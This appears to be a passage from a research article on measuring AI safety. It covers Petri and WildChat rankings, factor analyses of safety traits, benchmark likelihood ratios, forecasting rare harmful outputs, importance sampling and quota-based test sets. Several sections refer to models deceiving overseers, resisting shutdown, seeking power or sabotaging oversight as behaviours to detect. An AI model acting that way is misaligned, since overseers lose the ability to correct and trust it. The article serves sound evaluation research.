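OpenAI was judging its own models, and its judge, GPT-5.4, may favour replies that follow the policies it was trained on. Sheahan and Carroll therefore repeated the judging with o3. The order of the 15 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.971 and 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out a preference that both judges share. The match with Petri is more reassuring, because a strong bias toward OpenAI's models should have made the ranking differ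 from the one Anthropic's researchers produced.

The Petri ranking came from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), and the OpenAI researchers had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates. The chart mainly showed that models had become much better aligned during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 scored better still, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. The WildChat scores show a similar trend. If newer models do better on two tests, both tests will rank a mix of old and new models in much the same way, so the release dates alone could account for a good part of the 0.973.

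### A general safety trait or a shared set of common failures

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and say they don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general safety trait, so that a model that handles everyday requests badly will also tend to deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. If so, an inexpensive test on common requests would be informative about rare and dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's total score may itself depend largely on common failures, such as complying too readily with harmful requests, making things up or following instructions poorly. The two tests would then agree because they measure the same ordinary failures, and neither ranking would be very informative about the dangerous ones.

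*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides evidence for a general trait. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained 60.2% of the variation, while the next explained only 7.8%. The exception was self-preservation, which Petri targets. It had a slightly negative link to the general factor (−0.11), so a model's general score is almost useless for predicting it. The general factor also had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of the models' capabilities, so some of it may be competence. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only judge for all 37 behaviours. If a model's writing generally impressed the judge, that model's scores for unrelated behaviours would rise together.

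In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found no single trait that explained models' safety scores well. They collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so it is hard to call them simply "safer".

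The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored, because the two that define it are the only ones scored by a program that searches for fixed phrases. It is harder to attribute the independence of truthfulness from refusals to scoring. But all eight benchmarks test refusals or truthfulness, and none gives a model a chance to sabotage its overseers, so the study can't show whether ordinary failures predict sabotage.

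The way Petri computes its scores favours the second reading. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 scenarios and warns that the absolute score for a behaviour depends on how many scenarios could bring it out, which it calls "largely arbitrary". A Petri average therefore also depends on a prompt distribution, chosen by the people who wrote the scenarios. In the first version's results, the overall score for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 across models, while deception toward users stayed below about 0.08 and sycophancy below 0.04. Something else must explain most of the differences in the overall score. Cooperation with harmful requests, which are plentiful in WildChat, is a plausible candidate.

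A first experiment could use Petri's separate scores for each behaviour. Researchers would leave out the ordinary failures and check whether a model's WildChat score still predicts its rank on self-preservation, sabotage and undermining oversight. They would have to compare models of similar age and capability, because general improvement over time could otherwise produce the correlation again. If the correlation remained, the case for a general trait would be much stronger, and if it disappeared, common failures would be the better explanation. The experiment would need many more transcripts than the 362 per model in Petri 2.0, because recent models seldom do anything dangerous and a handful of cases is too few to rank them.

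Training experiments would be more conclusive. Researchers could train a model to resist being shut down while keeping its everyday answers the same, then replay WildChat with it. If the WildChat score stayed the same while Petri's self-preservation score got worse, a good score on ordinary chats would not rule out that failure. Leike reports that Anthropic used training data aimed specifically at agentic misalignment, and that the problem fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward, which hints that developers can change such behaviour separately. But Sonnet 4.5 also improved in other ways, so this doesn't show whether the targeted training left its everyday behaviour unchanged.

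## What small tests say about rare harms, from AdvBench to Anthropic's forecasts

Replaying chats measures failures on common requests. To test for rarer harms, researchers usually write the requests themselves. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Another, HarmBench, has 400 prompts in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). *HarmBench* (2024) introduced the set to provide a common standard for comparing attacks and defences, and reported first results covering 18 automated attack methods and 33 models.

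### AdvBench and HarmBench next to ordinary chats

Researchers disagree about how varied these prompts are. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on AdvBench for its "standardized and diverse distribution". In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as samples from a narrow region. She compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. When she measured similarity by shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the chat queries. With an embedding model, the scores were 0.19 and 0.055.

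These figures mainly show that prompts on one subject resemble each other. The recipes in a set of 520 would also resemble each other more than they resembled the queries in a general chat log. The figures don't include how similar the chat queries are to each other. If two random queries also score about 0.05, the benchmark prompts are no further from ordinary chats than ordinary chats are from one another. Kaur's other distance measures put AdvBench and HarmBench about as far from each other as from the chat queries, which also fits poorly with the idea of a single narrow region.

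A set of harmful requests is meant to differ from ordinary chat, so comparing it with real attackers' requests would be more useful. Kaur makes this point herself, but she knows of no large public collection of such requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse blunt phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use.

### How much a clean result proves

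Kaur also calculates how far a test without failures should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model is either unsafe, giving harmful responses to a share p_u of the test prompts, or safe, with a lower rate p_s. If the prompts are independent, an unsafe model gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p_u)^n, and a safe one with probability (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio

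Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds before the test that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ to get the odds after it. The test is strong evidence of safety if Λ is near 0 and no evidence if Λ is 1.

If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, the likelihood ratio Λ for passing all 520 AdvBench prompts is 0.77. After a pass, an evaluator who started at 50% should lower the probability that the model is unsafe to about 44%. The test would not be much more informative if the safe model never failed, because the unsafe model would still pass 59% of the time.

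Setting Λ to a chosen value τ and solving for n gives the number of prompts needed:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

The table shows how many failure-free prompts it takes to reduce the odds if the safe model's harm rate is half the unsafe model's.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
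| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench cuts the odds about fourteenfold, lowering the evaluator's probability from 50% to about 7%. These harm rates are shares of harmful requests, not of all messages, so evaluators who write their own prompts don't need the very large random samples it would take to find rare requests.

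The formula assumes independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153. This group size and correlation are only illustrative, and Kaur asks evaluators to report the real values.

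A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can also provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose a team of human testers draws harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at a harm rate of 0.1%. A team that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Evaluators therefore can't tell how much evidence a failed attack provides unless they try the same procedure on models whose safety they already know, which few of them do.

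### Anthropic's method of forecasting from the worst prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each response was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce the behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future prompts from a test of m prompts, they

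1. measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many responses or by calculating it from the model's own probabilities for a particular text
2. convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises
3. take the ten highest scores and pair each one with S, the share of test prompts that score at least as high
4. fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b
5. extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a probability

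With natural logarithms, the last step is

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, allows three basic shapes for the upper end of a distribution, and the line comes from their choice of the one called Gumbel.

This invented example fits the line to two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.0001 and the highest is 0.001. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, and the shares S are 1% and 0.1%. The line through these points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 prompts, the line gives a score of about −1.36, which is a probability of about 0.02. The worst future prompt would produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, even though no test prompt produced it more than once in 1,000.

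A deployment can also be risky when every prompt has a tiny elicitation probability. If each prompt gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt i. For 100,000 prompts with a probability of one in 100,000 each, the chance is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, using the line to estimate the unseen top of the distribution.

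### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the team needed deployments small enough to measure in full. A language model wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The team divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

Across four models, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If the average error and the share within a factor of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

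These experiments measured the probability of one fixed text, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them automatically for useful content. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

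The team then tested choices that rarely come up in chat logs, such as whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. It varied the system prompt (the developer's instructions that give a chatbot its role) and had the model answer multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only these two figures. When no test prompt had made the unwanted answer the likelier one, the errors were 0.14 for the team's method and 0.18 for the simpler one. The method's advantage was therefore much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

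In all of these experiments, the test prompts and the simulated deployment came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. They hope that past requests will usually represent future ones, so that a developer can build the test set from earlier usage or a small trial release. For a company with its own logs, this plan is reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who change their prompts when a model's defences change.

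### When the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt

A forecast can fail badly even if the test prompts do come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, proved that the difference between the forecast and the true highest score is approximately

error = T + C − G

T is noise from fitting a line to only a few scores, and it is positive on average for the ten scores that Jones and colleagues use. C depends on how the upper end of the distribution curves. G is zero or positive, and it appears when the deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that is absent from the test set by chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, concludes that the forecast is typically too high, which is the safer direction, unless G outweighs this tendency.

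If a kind of prompt makes up a share ε of requests, the chance that m test prompts contain none of it while N deployment prompts contain at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a kind of prompt makes up one request in 1,000, a randomly drawn test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 100,000 requests would contain about 100 such prompts. If the test's builders never included that kind of prompt, or took their prompts from a log whose users never wrote it, the test is certain to miss it. Fitting the line to more scores or using a more flexible curve doesn't help, because the test scores contain no information about the missing kind.

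Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in 85,601 English WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Their simple measure of risk was the probability that a response begins with a word from a list of offensive words. They drew test sets of 44 prompts, forecast the highest probability in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times for each combination of sizes. At some deployment sizes, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend with model size.

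The very small test sets probably explain part of this. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B with a similar measure, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of three other quantities, including the length of WildChat's recorded responses and how toxic a classifier rated them, were also too high on average with 5,000 prompts. The results for offensive words show that serious underestimates occur with real users' prompts, but not how common they are for other kinds of harm.

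Another of Schwarzer and Niekum's proofs shows why judging a test set by its overall resemblance to real traffic can mislead. They construct two distributions of risk scores that are almost identical by two standard measures of distance, yet have very different highest scores in a large enough deployment. They do this by adding a very risky kind of prompt that makes up only two in every N requests, which barely changes the average distance but largely determines the worst case. Kaur's similarity figures have the same weakness, although they compare the text of prompts rather than risk scores. Even if AdvBench closely resembled real attacks on average, it could lack the few riskiest ones.

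Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. They train it to reduce the forecast error, with safeguards to keep it from improving the forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, and the team tested the models only on kinds of prompt included in the training, so an evaluator still has to find out what the rare kinds are.

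### Estimating rare responses with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling because it is expensive. To see a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 10,000 attempts, and several times more to measure its frequency well. Importance sampling reduces this number by taking responses from a second model that misbehaves more often and correcting for the difference. If q(x) is the second model's probability of giving response x, and p(x) is the original model's, the estimate from k responses is

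(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses from the second model are harmful, and that each of these is 4,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimated rate for the original model is then 40/(100 × 4,000), or one in 10,000.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They altered each model to make harmful responses more likely and tuned the alteration to keep the estimates stable. Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and needed about 500 to measure a probability of around one in 10,000.

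Their results also show how much a test with one response per prompt can miss. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Counting every request that gets at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is a much looser standard than a typical failure rate, but it shows a difference between two models that looked identical in the single-response test.

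The efficiency gain can be much larger for extremely rare responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the second model specifically to produce the rare event. Their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, even with training included. They had to use small models (GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2) and artificial events, such as whether a particular word piece appears in a text, so that they could know the true probabilities. The method may not work as well for a subtle failure in a long agentic task.

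The second model also has to produce every important kind of harmful response that the original can give. If it almost never produces one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, much as a forecast is too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) measure how often a series of mixtures between the original model and a less safe version comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested this method on HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling they tested lacked Angell and colleagues' tuning.

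### Whose prompts the probabilities describe

These sampling methods measure how a model responds to a given prompt. To get the rate of harm in real use, an evaluator also has to weight each prompt by how often people send it. Importance sampling can give a precise probability of harm for every prompt in HarmBench, but HarmBench has no information about how often people send those prompts.

Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the tested models' safety training. These small changes often shifted the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A benchmark that included only the first wording would make the model look almost perfectly safe on that request.

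Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the wordings at random, nearly every request had some of its wordings in each group. The experiment shows that forecasts can work for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for requests nobody thought to test.

Pernice and Aranguri raise a similar doubt about Anthropic's forecasts. The regular pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities may depend more on how harmfulness varies among a dataset's prompts than on the model. If so, a line fitted to one set of prompts might not hold for another, even with the same model.

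Researchers have also applied rare-event methods to the choice of prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on inputs that a model often gets wrong, then corrects for oversampling them. It measured failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Failure rates differed by up to 2.4 times between models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. That precision applies to the mix of inputs the researchers specified.

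In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary and search for those that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. Their estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary, and they warn readers not to treat them as rates in real use. A chat log could supply more realistic proportions, but only for requests common enough to appear in it. Even OpenAI's replays of its own traffic can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating rare failures by simulating users who send ordinary prompts, but someone would still have to decide or measure how often the simulated users make each request.

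## Building test sets to quotas from real, expert-written and synthetic prompts

A chat log holds few rare requests, and prompts that researchers write themselves come in proportions unrelated to real use. An evaluator can work around both problems by setting a quota for each kind of prompt, then filling the quotas from several sources. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of how chatbots report political news. Most of the team work at Forum AI, which uses panels of experts to set standards for automated grading.

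### Three sources on one grid

Goldfarb and colleagues classify each prompt into one of nine policy areas, one of four kinds of task (such as asking for information or arguing from a given perspective) and one of five kinds of complexity, from factual to strategic. This gives 180 combinations, so even ten prompts for each would require 1,800. They don't report how many prompts each combination gets or how many come from each source.

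The real prompts come from forums and social media, and the team leaves their messy wording almost unchanged because a test made only of polished questions would miss failures caused by unclear ones. Experts add prompts that people seldom write, such as adversarial framings and edge cases. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and provide ideological counterparts to other prompts. For example, an evaluator could pair a request to argue for a tax cut with a request to argue against it. A log will seldom contain both requests in matching words, and a difference between the two answers can reveal a bias that neither shows alone.

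The team aims to keep 65% of the prompts the same from one round of testing to the next and replaces the others as the news changes. Scores on the fixed part can be compared across rounds. If an unchanged model scored 10 points lower on the new 35% than on the prompts they replaced, its overall score would fall by 3.5 points, but its score on the fixed part would stay the same. The team also keeps the prompts secret so that companies can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the mix.

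The paper's evidence concerns the grading. Two experts independently classified about 150 cited sources. They agreed well on the type of source (0.83, where 1 is perfect) and moderately on whether a state controlled it (0.69), and the automated judge largely reproduced their decisions. The team didn't compare the mix of prompts with a test built from prompts from a single source, so these results don't show that the mix works.

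*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) comes closer to testing a mix. It checked whether small test suites could detect seven defects in an AI agent in an airline setting. A suite of 30 scenarios without complications detected none. Suites of the same size that also included edge cases and harmless requests that look suspicious made 6 detections in 140 trials. Five of the six were of the same defect, so the benefit of mixing in this experiment was very narrow.

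### The arithmetic of quotas

After stratified sampling, which draws a chosen number of prompts from each group, the evaluator reweights the results to estimate the score on the target distribution:

estimate = Σ W_k × m_k

This is the weighted average from the first section, with W_k as the share of request type k in the target distribution and m_k as the model's mean score on the sampled prompts of that type. The number of prompts drawn from each type doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only for the precision of the estimate:

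variance = Σ W_k² × s_k² / n_k

Here n_k is the number of prompts of type k and s_k² is the variance of the scores within that type. For a pass-or-fail test with success rate p, s_k² is p(1 − p). The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

In the invented example, model A succeeds on 95% of everyday requests, 70% of data analysis and 60% of personal crises. The table gives model A's standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 1,000 prompts.

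| Everyday / data analysis / crisis prompts | Data analysis score | Crisis score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 90 / 10 | 4.8 | 15.5 | 0.80 |
| 400 / 300 / 300 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.01 |
| 810 / 170 / 20 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 0.77 |

Moving from 900/90/10 to 400/300/300 makes the crisis score more than five times as precise and the overall score only slightly less precise. The overall score loses some precision because everyday requests, which make up 90% of the target, now have fewer than half as many prompts, but 400 is still enough to measure an easy type of request fairly well.

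If the model passes all 300 crisis prompts, the evaluator can also rule out a failure rate above 1% without drawing 30,000 prompts at random. But the evaluator must reweight the results, because the plain average of all 1,000 would be about 77, while the reweighted estimate is about 92.4.

The last row of the table is the division that minimizes the error of the overall score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it by minimizing the variance for a fixed total number of prompts n, which gives

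n_k = n × W_k × s_k / Σ W_j × s_j

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It gives more prompts to types that are common or whose results vary a lot. In the example, it lowers the overall standard error by only 0.03 points compared with the proportional division, and it leaves 20 crisis prompts. An evaluator who cares about crises has to set a separate minimum for crisis prompts.

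Neyman allocation also requires the s_k, which nobody knows before the test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimated them with a smaller model when testing Qwen-3.5 9B on a corrected version of MMLU. The average squared error was about 84% of that from plain random sampling, compared with 91% when groups were sampled equally or in proportion to their size. These reductions are useful when grading is expensive, but the main reason for quotas is to get a usable score for each group.

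### One percent of every group

Stratified sampling keeps small groups small if it draws the same percentage from every group. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for guardrail models, which check prompts and responses for unsafe content. They divided unsafe prompts from an existing dataset, S-Eval, by nine risk categories and two languages, and safe prompts from WildChat by language. They drew 1% at random from each of the 20 groups, 1,993 prompts in total.

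This method includes every group but keeps each group's share of the original pool. A group of 20,000 prompts contributes 200, and a group of 2,000 contributes 20. If a guardrail model is right on 80% of those 20 prompts, its score for that group has a standard error of about 9 points. The same method would give the 900/90/10 division in the invented example.

The proportions that TRACE preserves also have little to do with real use, because they depend on how many prompts S-Eval's builders had in each category. In the final benchmark, 57% of prompts are unsafe. This affects the main score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that a guardrail model catches with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe.

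Suppose a model catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. With TRACE's mix of safe and unsafe prompts, its F1 would be about 91%, roughly what the best model, PolyGuard-8B, achieved on prompts. If only 5% of prompts were unsafe, its F1 would be about 47%, because most of its warnings would be false alarms. Wu and colleagues also use false-positive and false-negative rates, which don't depend on the ratio of safe to unsafe prompts.

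### Mixing sources within a group

The reweighted estimate is reliable only if the prompts in each group are a fair sample of requests of that type. Expert-written prompts usually aren't, because experts look for cases that models handle badly. Suppose that 100 of the 400 everyday prompts are trick questions on which model A succeeds only 75% of the time. Its everyday score falls from 95 to 90 and its overall estimate from 92.4 to 87.9, although it handles ordinary requests as well as before.

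An evaluator can avoid this by recording the source of each prompt, estimating rates from the real ones alone and reporting results for the expert-written and synthetic ones separately, but this leaves fewer prompts for estimating each rate. A rare group may have hardly any real prompts, and then the evaluator can learn how a model handles the experts' cases but not how often it fails with users. Goldfarb and colleagues don't describe reweighting their results, so their scores are best read as performance on a chosen set of questions.

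### The skew of synthetic prompts

A language model can fill an empty cell cheaply, but the prompts it writes are also skewed. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, found this when generating prompts to train a model. They repeatedly showed Meta's Llama 3 base model three to five examples from a set of 5,000 and had it write another, until they had 100 million different prompts. They report that the results included too many common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, and too few long or specialized ones, such as medical questions with detailed symptoms and lab results.

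To correct the skew, they sorted the prompts into a million clusters and, for each training round, took one prompt from each of 50,000 clusters. A model trained this way averaged 7.89 across five benchmarks, compared with 7.79 for one trained on randomly chosen prompts. It did better on all five, but by no more than 0.24 points. Clustering can only rebalance existing prompts, so any kind of request that the model writing them never produced stays missing.

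*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), a newer study of test questions, found the opposite skew. The study evaluated a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
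|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Academic calendar | none | 7.5% |
| Internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |

The students asked mostly about a few topics, while the synthetic questions covered the documents widely. This is compatible with ALMA because the two generators started from different material. Llama imitated examples of typical requests, and Gemini Notebook generated questions from a collection of documents.

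Kucia and Gawlik tested three ways of searching the documents, and relying on the synthetic questions would have led to a poor choice among them. For synthetic questions, the right page was among the top five results 82% to 90% of the time. For the 165 student questions that had a page to find, the figure was 53% to 55%. The slowest method, at 2.7 seconds per question, was the best on synthetic questions but had no advantage on the students' questions. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done as well on the students' questions as the best method.

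Reweighting would not have solved this problem, because the gap remained when Kucia and Gawlik controlled for the category of question. The synthetic questions must therefore also have differed from the students' questions within categories. They differed in length, and they may also have borrowed ideas from the documents they were written from, since *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) identifies model-written queries that mention concepts from the answer that are missing from human queries. Also, 49% of the students' questions could not be answered from a single page, while every synthetic question could. The students' questions came from a survey at one faculty, so they are not a perfect record of real use either.

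More detailed instructions can make synthetic prompts more realistic, but they may also introduce errors. For *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues had six models write 118,098 searches for the British car marketplace Autotrader. These averaged 17.6 words, compared with 4.8 for real searches. Telling the models to write fragments or noun phrases brought the results closer to real searches, but also seemed to produce more searches that didn't match the intended request, usually because they left out a requirement. Among the searches that every tested system got wrong, judge models found such mismatches in 38–42% of those written with style instructions, compared with 28% of those written with only a personality description. A test with such errors can mark a correct answer as wrong.

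Synthetic prompts can give misleading results even when they are shortened. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared ordinary search of the Danish National Encyclopedia with a more compute-intensive method, in which a language model first drafts a hypothetical answer to search with. The second method found sources for an additional 14.2% of real queries and an additional 32.9% of synthetic queries that a model had shortened to keywords, so the synthetic queries overstated the need for the drafting step.

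Synthetic prompts can also make models look worse. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that don't exist. All five did so more often on synthetic prompts than on questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. The paper treats the Stack Overflow rates as a minimum for real use, which is correct only if users' requests cause the error at least as often as the Stack Overflow questions.

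### Finding gaps with a model's internal features

The methods so far require someone to list the groups or to have a large collection of prompts. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model's internal activity to find subjects that benchmarks miss. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of features. Each feature ideally responds to one concept, and another model gives it a short description.

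The researchers ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how strongly each feature responded, averaged over the length of each item. The coverage of a concept in a benchmark is

coverage = total response of the concept / average total response of all concepts

A value of 1 means average coverage, and the researchers averaged these values over the ten benchmarks. A few concepts, including discussions of English Premier League football, had very high coverage, but most had little. About 1% of concepts (314) were practically absent from all ten benchmarks, including regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining why it needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play was among the concepts with the lowest coverage above zero.

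Some of these gaps are unsurprising, since the ten benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions and short tests of knowledge, reasoning or bias. A school mathematics problem gives a model no reason to ask for more information. The method is more useful for finding gaps in what a benchmark is supposed to test. For instance, AGI Eval is a reasoning benchmark, but it lacked a concept described as the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence.

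The coverage scores hardly changed when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 20% of the items. Another model's features gave similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. Ghosh and Mathai (2026) give more reason for caution about single features in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that only 2% of one autoencoder's features were reproducible under a strict one-to-one comparison after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

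Autoencoders may also favor common concepts, which is a bigger problem for finding rare requests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features occurred more often than others, the autoencoders recovered only the most frequent ones. A rare concept can therefore be missing from the list of features used to find gaps. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method also can't find concepts the model doesn't represent.

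Once evaluators know which features a test lacks, they can have a model write prompts that target those features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, did this for safety training. The team generated prompts from descriptions of the missing features and kept only those that activated the intended feature. The resulting set covered 99.74% of the target features, while random synthetic prompts left many uncovered at the same budget. Coverage was this high largely because the team kept only prompts that activated their targets. The result doesn't show that people would write such prompts, and a feature's description may be wrong.

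### Choosing groups and anticipating unknown ones

People who build a test to quotas decide how to group the requests and how much each group counts. If they publish each group's score, a wrong weight does limited damage. For example, if crises were 0.05% of requests instead of 1%, and everyday requests filled the difference, model A's overall score would rise from 92.4 to 92.7, but its crisis score would still be 60. Readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own, as they can on the web page that Jung and colleagues built for Arena's votes.

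The choice of groups is harder to undo. If "personal crisis" includes both suicidal messages and signs of psychosis, a good average can hide poor responses to one of them, and readers can't separate the two unless the builders labelled them. Finer groups help, but each gets fewer prompts. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) also notes that each level added to a tree of categories is another chance to leave out a branch.

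Unrealistic prompts are sometimes acceptable, since an attacker may well write something that no ordinary user would. Petrova and Burden had people review their machine-generated scenarios for realism, but the scenarios still got only moderate plausibility ratings. Petrova and Burden attribute these ratings to the deliberate attacks they included to test the models' limits.

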